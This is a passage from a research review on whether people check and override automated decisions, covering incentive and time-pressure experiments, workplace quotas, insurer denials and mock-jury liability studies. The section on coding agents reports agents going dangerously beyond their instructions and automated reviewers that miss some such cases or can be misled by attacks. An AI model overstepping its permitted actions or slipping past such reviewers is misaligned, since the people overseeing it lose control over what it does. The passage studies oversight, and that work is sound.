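| About equal: accuracy | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.599 |

Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose results they could estimate more precisely, so the overall figures are not simple averages of the rows below them. A simple average across the three kinds of photograph shows a smaller fall in acceptance, from 0.48 under standard pay to 0.21 with the flat bonus and 0.33 with the targeted one. On either calculation, a bonus of a few pence made people far less willing to accept the AI's answer.

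The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The flat bonus lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point, and the targeted bonus raised it by one. The targeted bonus helped most where people usually beat the AI, raising accuracy from 0.499 to 0.573. Holstein and colleagues report all these differences as statistically significant, but the evidence for them is weaker than that suggests. The overall differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the gain where people were better is about a quarter. With 60 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall in acceptance, which was well over one standard deviation.

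Participants had a financial reason to reject the AI's answers too often. Under the flat bonus, a correct answer earned 6p if the participant solved the photograph and 3p if they accepted the AI's answer. If the AI was 90 percent likely to be right and the participant 50 percent, accepting would earn 2.7p on average and solving would earn 3p. A participant who did not mind the effort or the lost time would therefore earn more by ignoring the AI, even though it was more accurate. The targeted bonus gave a stronger incentive to solve, at 9p for a correct answer instead of 3p for accepting one, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low. Participants in that scheme accepted about 10 percent of the AI's answers when a bonus was available and 45 percent when it was not.

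Even on photographs where the AI was usually better, people with a bonus accepted its answers much less often. Holstein and colleagues call this under-reliance, but accuracy on these photographs went up. This must be partly because many people who chose to "solve" a photograph then gave the same answer as the AI. An insurer that paid such a bonus would see fewer acceptances in its log, but it could not conclude that staff were correcting more decisions.

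Some participants did this deliberately to collect the money. The rate at which people chose to solve a photograph and then submitted the AI's answer was 0.173 under standard pay, 0.318 with the targeted bonus and 0.454 with the flat bonus. Some of these matches were innocent, since an honest attempt will often lead to the same answer. But participants also described the tactic, and one explained that when the AI confirmed an answer, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment." The software could not distinguish people who had looked hard at the photograph from people who had remembered the AI's label for a few seconds.

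The targeted bonus also increased participants' reported mental load compared with standard pay. They finished about 23.6 photographs, compared with 25.4 under standard pay and 26.9 with the flat bonus. Multiplying these figures by accuracy gives roughly 15 correct answers with the targeted bonus, 16 under standard pay and 17 with the flat bonus. An employer with a long queue might therefore prefer either of the other schemes. A hospital would probably accept fewer completed cases in return for fewer mistakes, provided someone else could see the waiting patients.

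A targeted bonus also depends on the AI's confidence scores being a good guide to its accuracy, so Holstein and colleagues adjusted the scores beforehand. If the insurer's software misreads the plumber's note with high confidence, the scheme will offer the reviewer no bonus for opening the file, so she will have the least financial reason to check when the software gives no warning of an error.

### Paying people to admit that they do not know

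The participants in that experiment always had to give an answer. At work, someone who doubts the software but cannot replace its decision may be able to escalate the case, which means admitting that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit not knowing and whether money restores that willingness.

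All participants received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's shirts, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model that Marcoccia and colleagues had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for those who could consult it. The gap was larger in a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, at 44 percent against 3 percent.

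The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They could therefore expect to gain from answering only when they were more than 50 percent sure. In the second experiment the researchers explained the payments once, at the start, and in the third they repeated the explanation before every question.

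The payments made people more careful with the AI. In the third experiment, participants consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions with the payments, compared with 5.3 without them, and the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. The payments made no difference to accuracy among participants without the AI, so they helped mainly by leading people to resist bad advice.

The payments did much less to make participants willing to say "I don't know". Among participants with the AI, the share of questions they declined rose from 0.02 to 0.08. People offered the same payments without the AI declined 0.41 of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of the payments, but the payments raised both rates by similar amounts. The AI's own effect was much larger than that of the payments.

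When money was at stake, participants with access to the AI were more confident and lost more. In the third experiment, those with both the AI and money at stake got 16 percent of the questions right and about 76 percent wrong, an average loss of 6 cents a question. Those without the AI lost about half a cent a question. In the second experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from 38 to 74 on a scale of 100 when money was at stake.

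That rise in confidence limits the effect of incentives. Money and blame change how likely an error must seem before a person overrides the software, but they do not directly change how likely the person thinks an error is. If a fluent answer convinces the reviewer that the software is almost certainly right, she may accept it even under a policy that treats overrides generously.

The fourth experiment is closest to ordinary office software, because the AI's answer appeared whether or not the participant wanted it. The results were much the same. With money at stake, the share of correct answers among people with the AI rose from 7% to 14%, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 1% to 7%.

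Calling all of these participants gullible would be unfair, because they did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Several newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so people could reasonably expect from everyday experience that an AI would know the colour of a shirt. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Relying on the advice instead of saying "I don't know" would often be sensible in that case.

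Shaw and Nave (2026) also found that incentives have limited effect. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' account of the experiments, Shaw and Nave secretly varied an AI's accuracy. Participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, a pattern Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Neither incentives nor time pressure removed it. The experiments did not measure whether people declined to answer, so they provide little evidence about escalation.

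The stakes in all these experiments were small. Participants could earn at most £1.80 from their answers in the photograph task and 60 cents in the film quiz, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that larger sums or a threat to someone's reputation might have more effect. The tasks were also short, so participants had little time to become bored with checking, learn the AI's weak points or find better ways of gaming a bonus. The online participants had no boss, so they did not risk losing a promotion or getting a reputation for being difficult.

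Larger stakes might strengthen the effects or reverse them, depending on which decisions they applied to. Marcoccia and colleagues charged people the same for a wrong answer whether it came from the AI or from themselves, while many employees expect more trouble for their own errors. None of these researchers promised participants that they would not be penalised for a mistaken override. Their results show that rewards and accountability can change how much people check and accept automated advice, but they only indirectly support the idea that protection from blame would do the same.

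### Errors that the person does not notice

People can override an error only if they suspect one, and experience with a system does not always make them suspicious. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave practising physicians repeated evidence that an AI was wrong. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an imaginary disease, deciding each time whether to give a new drug and then seeing whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

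In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians gave it to 89 percent of the patients with the "high" label and 56 percent of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. The correct answer for both was 50. If the patients had been real, many in the "low" group would have gone without a useful treatment because of a worthless label.

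The physicians' decisions helped to hide the error. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients and about 14 of the 30 "low" patients would recover, so anyone comparing the totals would think the AI had been right. The totals differed only because the physicians had treated fewer of the "low" patients. To see this, they needed to compare only the patients who had received the drug, who recovered at about the same rate in both groups.

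The drug in the second experiment had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the "high" patients and 37 percent of the "low" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. They missed both that the AI's labels were wrong and that the drug didn't work.

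Vinas and colleagues did not vary pay or blame, so their experiments cannot show whether rewarding accuracy would have made the physicians compare the figures more carefully. But the physicians would have had no use for a promise of protection for overriding, since they saw no reason to override. Attitudes to AI did not explain the result. In the first experiment, physicians who were more positive about AI, or who thought this system more reliable, were not significantly more influenced by its labels.

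The task was much simpler than medical practice. The physicians had no patient histories, test results or colleagues to consult, and 60 cases may be too few to reject a label that nobody has questioned. General practitioners also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which protects patients when the classifications are sound. The instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues think it quite possible that physicians would have taken the recoveries more seriously if the instructions had described the system as experimental.

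## Workload and time pressure

Staff usually find an automated system's mistakes only by checking its decisions, which takes time. A claims reviewer has to compare the file with the software's decision even when the decision is right. If her employer counts finished cases, this leaves her less time for the rest of her queue. When she finds a mistake, she needs more time to write the justification for overriding it. A quota can therefore discourage staff from overriding decisions even where nobody blames them for doing so.

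### How many overrides fit into an hour

Suppose a reviewer must finish 60 claims an hour, and needs 20 seconds to accept a decision and 6 minutes to override one. Accepting all 60 would take 20 minutes, leaving her 40 minutes for overrides. Each override takes 5 minutes and 40 seconds longer than an acceptance, so she has time for seven. If she made an eighth, she would have 16 claims unfinished at the end of the hour.

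A caseworker with a quota of sixty claims an hour might have time to correct only seven. If the software got one claim in ten wrong, she would see six errors an hour on average, but eight or more in about one hour in four. In those hours she would have to either miss her quota or accept a decision she knew was wrong. Whether a claimant got a correction would then depend partly on how many other mistakes the software had made that hour.

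The example also assumes an unusually fast reviewer, because few people could find a buried error in 20 seconds. The table shows what happens if she spends longer on the claims she accepts, while an override still takes a total of 6 minutes.

| Time spent on each accepted claim | Overrides that fit into the hour |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 7 |
| 40 seconds | 3 |
| 50 seconds | 1 |
| 60 seconds | 0 |

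A claims reviewer who gives every claim a full minute may find the errors but has no time to correct them. She will probably skim most claims and slow down only for those that look odd at first glance, so she could easily miss a detail such as a plumber's note near the back of a file.

### Watching a machine while doing other work

People who have other work to do can miss failures they could otherwise spot. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who monitored an automated system for failures. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. When they had other tasks as well, they were prone to missing failures, which the researchers called automation-induced complacency.

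Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined what busy people fail to check. In the first of their two experiments, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, most of them had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis. They could usually verify it by opening two to four readings, each shown for ten seconds. Meanwhile they had two other jobs, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

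In two earlier experiments with a similar simulation, 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 percent in the other. Manzey and colleagues explain that most of these participants had not checked the readings properly, and that only a minority of those who checked everything made the mistake. People who had seen the aid fail during training were also less inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. More time to check would probably have prevented many of these errors, but not all, because some people who opened the right readings discounted them or failed to take them in.

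Automation can also free up time for checking. In another experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, participants whose aid made repairs automatically unless they vetoed them spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than participants who had to make the repairs by hand. The two groups were under different time pressure and practice also affected the results, so the difference may not be due to automation alone. The result is still consistent with how quotas work, since a reviewer can spend the time that software saves on checking only if her employer doesn't raise the quota to absorb it.

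### AI advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a deadline. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some participants saw the recommendation alongside the alien's symptoms, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it.

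The main experiment had 316 participants. About half worked with timers on the screen, one of which recommended taking no more than 60 seconds per puzzle. Nothing happened to those who took longer. The last two columns of the table show how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its answer was wrong or inferior. The accuracy figures count an inferior medicine as half right.

| | Accuracy: no timer | Accuracy: timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer | Seconds per puzzle: timer | Flawed advice followed: no timer | Flawed advice followed: timer |
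|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI's advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

When the advice came first, the timer made people much more likely to follow it where it was flawed. But they also worked almost twice as fast and lost only three points of accuracy, while people without the AI lost fifteen. Relying on a fairly good adviser is a sensible response to a deadline, and an employer with a long queue could use these figures to defend a quota, though the people affected by the flawed advice would have more reason to object.

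The same researchers had found no significant rise in an earlier experiment, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. On average, people shown the advice first followed flawed recommendations 51 percent of the time without timers and 56 percent with them. Participants who had worked with a timer kept up the same pace after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Staff may likewise keep skimming for a while after an employer relaxes a quota.

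Results for experts are more mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they assessed half of the images under time pressure. In about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinically important 25 percent threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

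Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, and the experts gave more weight to the AI when hurried. Only about 40 of the 560 estimates (7%) were reversals, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in their frequency. The AI improved the experts' performance overall and reduced the harm time pressure did to it.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, also found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, without a clear rise in how often they accepted its errors. They showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and gave a final answer.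 They changed their answers on 17.7 percent of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and 14.8 percent of those seen for 10 seconds.

On the pairs the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by 44 percent with 2 seconds of viewing time and by 31 percent with 10 seconds. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment was a weak test of whether time pressure makes people accept more of its errors.

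The results of Hua and colleagues also support the case for restricting overrides. With the system's help, participants were right 77.6 percent of the time after viewing for 2 seconds and 79.8 percent after viewing for 10 seconds. They would have done far better by accepting every verdict. The extra time helped only slightly because they still rejected correct verdicts and missed wrong ones.

Results from other experiments differ on the direction of the effect. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people rely more on AI advice and judge less well when to follow it. It also found that people who stood to lose money spent 40 percent longer on their first decision and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but did not use the advice any better. In a missile-planning exercise by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, participants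 used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Swaroop and colleagues describe a similar result from experiments in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Having less time to reconsider usually made people rely on the advice less, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it. This suggests that hurried people often choose whichever option needs the least further work, which in most offices is accepting the software's decision.

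### Nurses on the telephone and doctors signing denials

Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, employs nurses to advise callers by telephone and decide how urgently they need care. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses said managers routinely criticised staff who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, or summoned them to performance meetings. They said call times counted towards their monthly scores.

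Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers' only criticism of a call was its length. She once stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal patient while waiting for the police, knowing the call would spoil her average for weeks. Another nurse cut short a conversation with a woman who had just received a terminal diagnosis, because she feared a reprimand. Alvarez Sanchez had not seen anyone lose their job over long calls.

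Kaiser told The Markup that it does not judge staff by their average call length or hold them to call-time targets, and that people review and oversee the tools in its call centres. The nurses' union was about to negotiate a new contract, with AI a likely issue, so both sides had reasons to put their case strongly. The nurses describe pressure to hurry, but none of their examples involves rejecting an automated decision. Still, a nurse who doubted a program's advice would need time on the call to check it.

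The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that a system called PxDx let doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Citing company documents, ProPublica said the doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a lawsuit that followed, the plaintiffs' third amended complaint (2024) alleges that doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands.

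If those figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 29 doctors working full time for the two months. A doctor who signs a whole batch doesn't consider the claims individually, so she has no chance to doubt any of them, and a promise not to punish her for overriding would make no difference.

Cigna called the ProPublica report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on workplace benefits.

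The court has not decided who is right. In its main ruling so far, on 31 March 2025 (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some claims but let others go ahead, including claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). In August 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence and asked for more time in a joint stipulation. The court had not yet considered whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients in a class action.

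### Developers who approve almost everything

Software development provides unusually good records of people quickly approving automated actions. Many developers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software and may ask permission before taking a risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. The company calls the problem approval fatigue, and it resembles the alert fatigue familiar in hospitals.

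A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent approves about 99 percent of the requests it sees, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Yet it rejected 90 percent of the test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. Checking whether a reviewer is paying attention therefore requires knowing which requests were bad.

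Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

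The testers were not working on their own projects, and approving the command did no damage, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a real database. Anthropic also sells the product that does better in the comparison. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is what one would expect if repeated requests wear down attention. Users also push back more on rarer, more substantial requests, rejecting 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests.

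Developers also reduce their own checking by turning off approval requests. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *ai agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, although even new users let it run without approvals in about a fifth of sessions.

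Both companies concluded that people should see fewer requests. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default for users on several of its plans. It still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier article gives a reason for that advice, reporting that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the check could be a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully.

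Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how much time this can free. Of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent, 720 would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases, which left three for the user. At 20 seconds each, 720 requests would take a person four hours, whereas spending six minutes on each of the remaining three would take 18 minutes. But the person would not see any actions that the automated reviewer had wrongly approved, and Trębacz and colleagues found that some attacks could mislead it.

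### Protection when there is no time to check

Protection from blame does little for a reviewer whose main problem is lack of time. In the blame formula from the theory section, a missed quota adds to the burden of overriding, c. If both mistakes carry a blame of 1 and c is 0.1, removing all blame for wrong overrides lowers her threshold for overriding from 0.55 to 0.10. But if a missed quota raises c to 1, her threshold is 1 with or without the protection, so she never gains by overriding.

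She also needs time to form a doubt. If she knows only that the software gets 5 percent of claims wrong and cannot open the file, she must assume a 5 percent chance of error for every claim. Even if she would override at a 10 percent chance, she will accept every decision. Paying people to check has the same limit. Holstein and colleagues did this with a targeted bonus, which also increased mental load.

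Protection can help indirectly if it makes overriding quicker. A reviewer who fears blame may write a long defence of each override. If a short note were enough and cut the time per override from 6 minutes to 3, she could fit 15 overrides into the hour instead of seven. Her employer could also count each 6-minute override as 18 finished claims, because it takes 18 times as long as an acceptance. Overriding would then not lower her count, though she might be tempted to pick easy overrides that took less than 6 minutes.

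Proper checking would still need more staff or a lower quota. If the reviewer spent one minute on each claim she accepted and six minutes on each of three overrides, 60 claims would take her 75 minutes, so the employer would have to lower the quota to 48 or pay for a quarter more time. None of the experiments above varied staffing in a real workplace, so they cannot show how many accepted errors the extra time would prevent.

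One way researchers have tried to use limited time better is to send people only the cases where the AI has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 such items, 76 of which the AI had got wrong, so they spent their time where it was most likely to be useful. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could easily have been due to chance. Like the targeted bonus, this scheme does nothing about errors the AI makes with high confidence.

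Another approach is to have staff give their own answer before they see the automated advice. Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at the half of their participants who most often followed flawed advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55 percent when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, answering first slowed them down without making them more accurate. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that an employer could reserve the slower procedure for difficult cases and for the staff who defer most. Those staff would need a lower quota, because the added step would otherwise give them a new reason to rush.

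## Mock-jury experiments: who is blamed when a doctor rejects the machine's advice

A doctor who doubts an AI system's advice has to guess how much blame she would face for wrongly overriding it (O in the theory section) and how much for accepting it when it is wrong (A). Real lawsuits offer little guidance so far. Guha and Mello at Stanford reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, not all of them in health care. Most malpractice claims settle out of court and the rest can take years, so researchers have turned to mock juries.

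Members of the public read a short account of a malpractice case, called a vignette, and judge the doctor as a juror would. The researchers write several versions and give each participant one at random. The patient is harmed in every version, because otherwise there would be no lawsuit, and the versions typically differ only in what the AI reported and how the doctor responded. If one group blames the doctor more than another, the difference must be due to either the change in the story or chance.

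### Two doses of a cancer drug

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March 2020. The participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted this advice or rejected it and gave the other dose, so there were four versions of the story. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less liability.

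For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
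|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 900 mg | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 4,500 mg | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 900 mg | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4,500 mg | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In a 2020 experiment, mock jurors rated a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose 1.90 points higher than one who rejected it. They rated a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose about half a point lower than one who accepted it. Some legal scholars had expected the opposite, because malpractice law traditionally protects doctors who keep to standard care.

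In the 2020 ratings, the doctor scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whether or not it was the standard dose. She scored 0.68 points higher if she gave the standard dose, whether or not she was following the AI. When she rejected nonstandard advice and gave the standard dose, she therefore gained 0.68 points but lost 1.22.

In 2023, American participants gave ratings only 0.42 points higher when the doctor agreed with the AI, and 0.29 points higher when the doctor chose the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a successful replication, and the four ratings are in the same order as before. But rejecting the AI's advice to give the standard dose lowered ratings by 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in the earlier survey. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, although the two surveys also worded the question differently.

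The German doctors were more lenient than either sample of the public, but they too rated a colleague 0.72 points lower for rejecting standard advice. The doctors came from four university hospitals and may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than the experts a court would appoint.

These ratings can be used to compare the two mistakes fairly directly, because the doctor receives the same advice and either follows it or doesn't. Tobia and colleagues treat the AI as wrong in the versions where the doctor accepted its advice and right in those where she rejected it. But readers of the story learn only that the dose she chose harmed the patient, and the other dose might have done so too.

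The ratings also don't reflect that an American judge can rule for a doctor before trial if the doctor indisputably followed accepted practice. So a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice and gives the ordinary dose may be safer than her rating of 4.55 suggests, because her case might never reach a jury.

### A missed brain bleed

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues asked people to decide whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* that 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed a cancer. The table gives the percentage who sided with the plaintiff (the patient's side).

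| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| The AI missed it too, and 1 percent of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| The AI flagged it, and 50 percent of its flags are false alarms | 48.8 | 73.1 |

Mock jurors judged a radiologist significantly more harshly for rejecting an AI's correct alarm about a bleed than for missing the bleed without any AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, they were slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, but chance could explain that difference. The jurors had some reason to be stricter after an alarm, since it gave the radiologist a specific reason to look again.

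Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more forgiving of the doctor. In the bleed case, support for the plaintiff fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. In the cancer case, it fell by only 5.6 points. With about 136 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the benefit of disclosing error rates may depend on the kind of case.

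In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic" and sympathise more with a radiologist once they know that it makes mistakes. But they may also misunderstand the false-alarm figure. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed. If it catches 41 of the bleeds and raises 41 false alarms, half of its alarms are false and about 1 percent of its all-clears are wrong, as in the vignettes, but it classifies 950 of the 1,000 scans correctly. A juror who thinks "50 percent" means that the AI is wrong about half of all scans will excuse the radiologist too readily.

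Radiologists don't choose between the situations that produced the 72.9 and 50.0 figures, because those situations depend on what the AI reported. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't measure how much blame a radiologist adds by overriding the AI. Once the AI has flagged a scan, she can either accept the alarm or clear the scan. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient may have needless tests or, in this scenario, may go without a clot-dissolving stroke drug. She is less likely to be sued for that than for missing a bleed.

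Suppose a doctor has a 5 percent chance of being blamed if she accepts a false alarm and a 72.9 percent chance if she clears a scan with a real bleed. If she cared only about blame, she would clear a flagged scan only when she thought the chance of a bleed was below about 6 percent. If jurors knew the false-alarm rate, that threshold would rise to about 9 percent, which is still very cautious. Such caution may be right where a missed bleed does far more harm than a false alarm. But it also leads to further tests, and Baird points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of these tests and everyone shares the cost.

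### Reading the scan twice

The same team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleed. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

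In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. About 75 percent of participants sided with the plaintiff in the single-read version (106 of 142), compared with 53 percent in the double-read version (74 of 140). A gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments.

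The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were responding to how the radiologist had worked. They applied a form of process accountability without being asked to. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading the scan twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. A radiologist who read the scan twice with the AI's alarm on the screen might get less sympathy.

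The 53 percent is close to the 56.3 percent for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment. Nobody yet knows whether a double read also helps when the AI has missed the abnormality, according to *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) in the managed care journal AJMC. Jurors' approval also doesn't show that reading twice catches more bleeds.

### Blame whichever way the doctor chooses

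*Artificial intelligence in medicine and the negative outcome penalty paradox* (2025) argues that a jury may punish a doctor for a bad outcome whether she overruled the AI or accepted its answer. The patient's lawyer can ask why she ignored a sophisticated tool in the first case, or why she relied on a machine instead of her own judgment in the second.

The mock juries partly support this argument. Doctors can be blamed whether they accept or reject the advice, but the risks are often unequal. In the bleed case, half of the participants sided against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. But 56.3 percent did so when there was no AI, which suggests that they were mostly punishing the radiologist for missing the bleed. Participants were harsher than in the no-AI case only when the radiologist had rejected a correct alarm. In the dosage experiments, too, people judged doctors who accepted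 standard advice more kindly than doctors who rejected it.

Doctors see risks in both following and rejecting a machine's advice. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary system that recommended drug doses. All ten worried that doctors would rely on it without thinking, and one admitted that this would be "very tempting" on a busy day. Another feared that a written rejection would lead to awkward questions in court about which guidelines the doctor had relied on and how well the doctor knew them.

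Most of the ten said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, which Mansi and Riedl attribute to fear of extra liability. If the mock jurors are a good guide, doing so could increase a doctor's liability, because the jurors punished doctors who disregarded a correct alarm. Mansi and Riedl also cite earlier research in which doctors misjudged their legal risks and policy changes did little to change their perceptions. A hospital that introduced better protection might therefore see little change until its doctors believed in it.

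Larger and more practical evidence suggests the worry is common but far from universal. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists who worked with an AI for detecting brain bleeds worried about being legally vulnerable when they overrode it. Experience may reduce the fear. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that some radiologists in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with a program that prioritised chest X-rays, but soon became comfortable overriding it. They had access to the patient's history and earlier images, which the program did not.

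### Whether legal risk changes what doctors do

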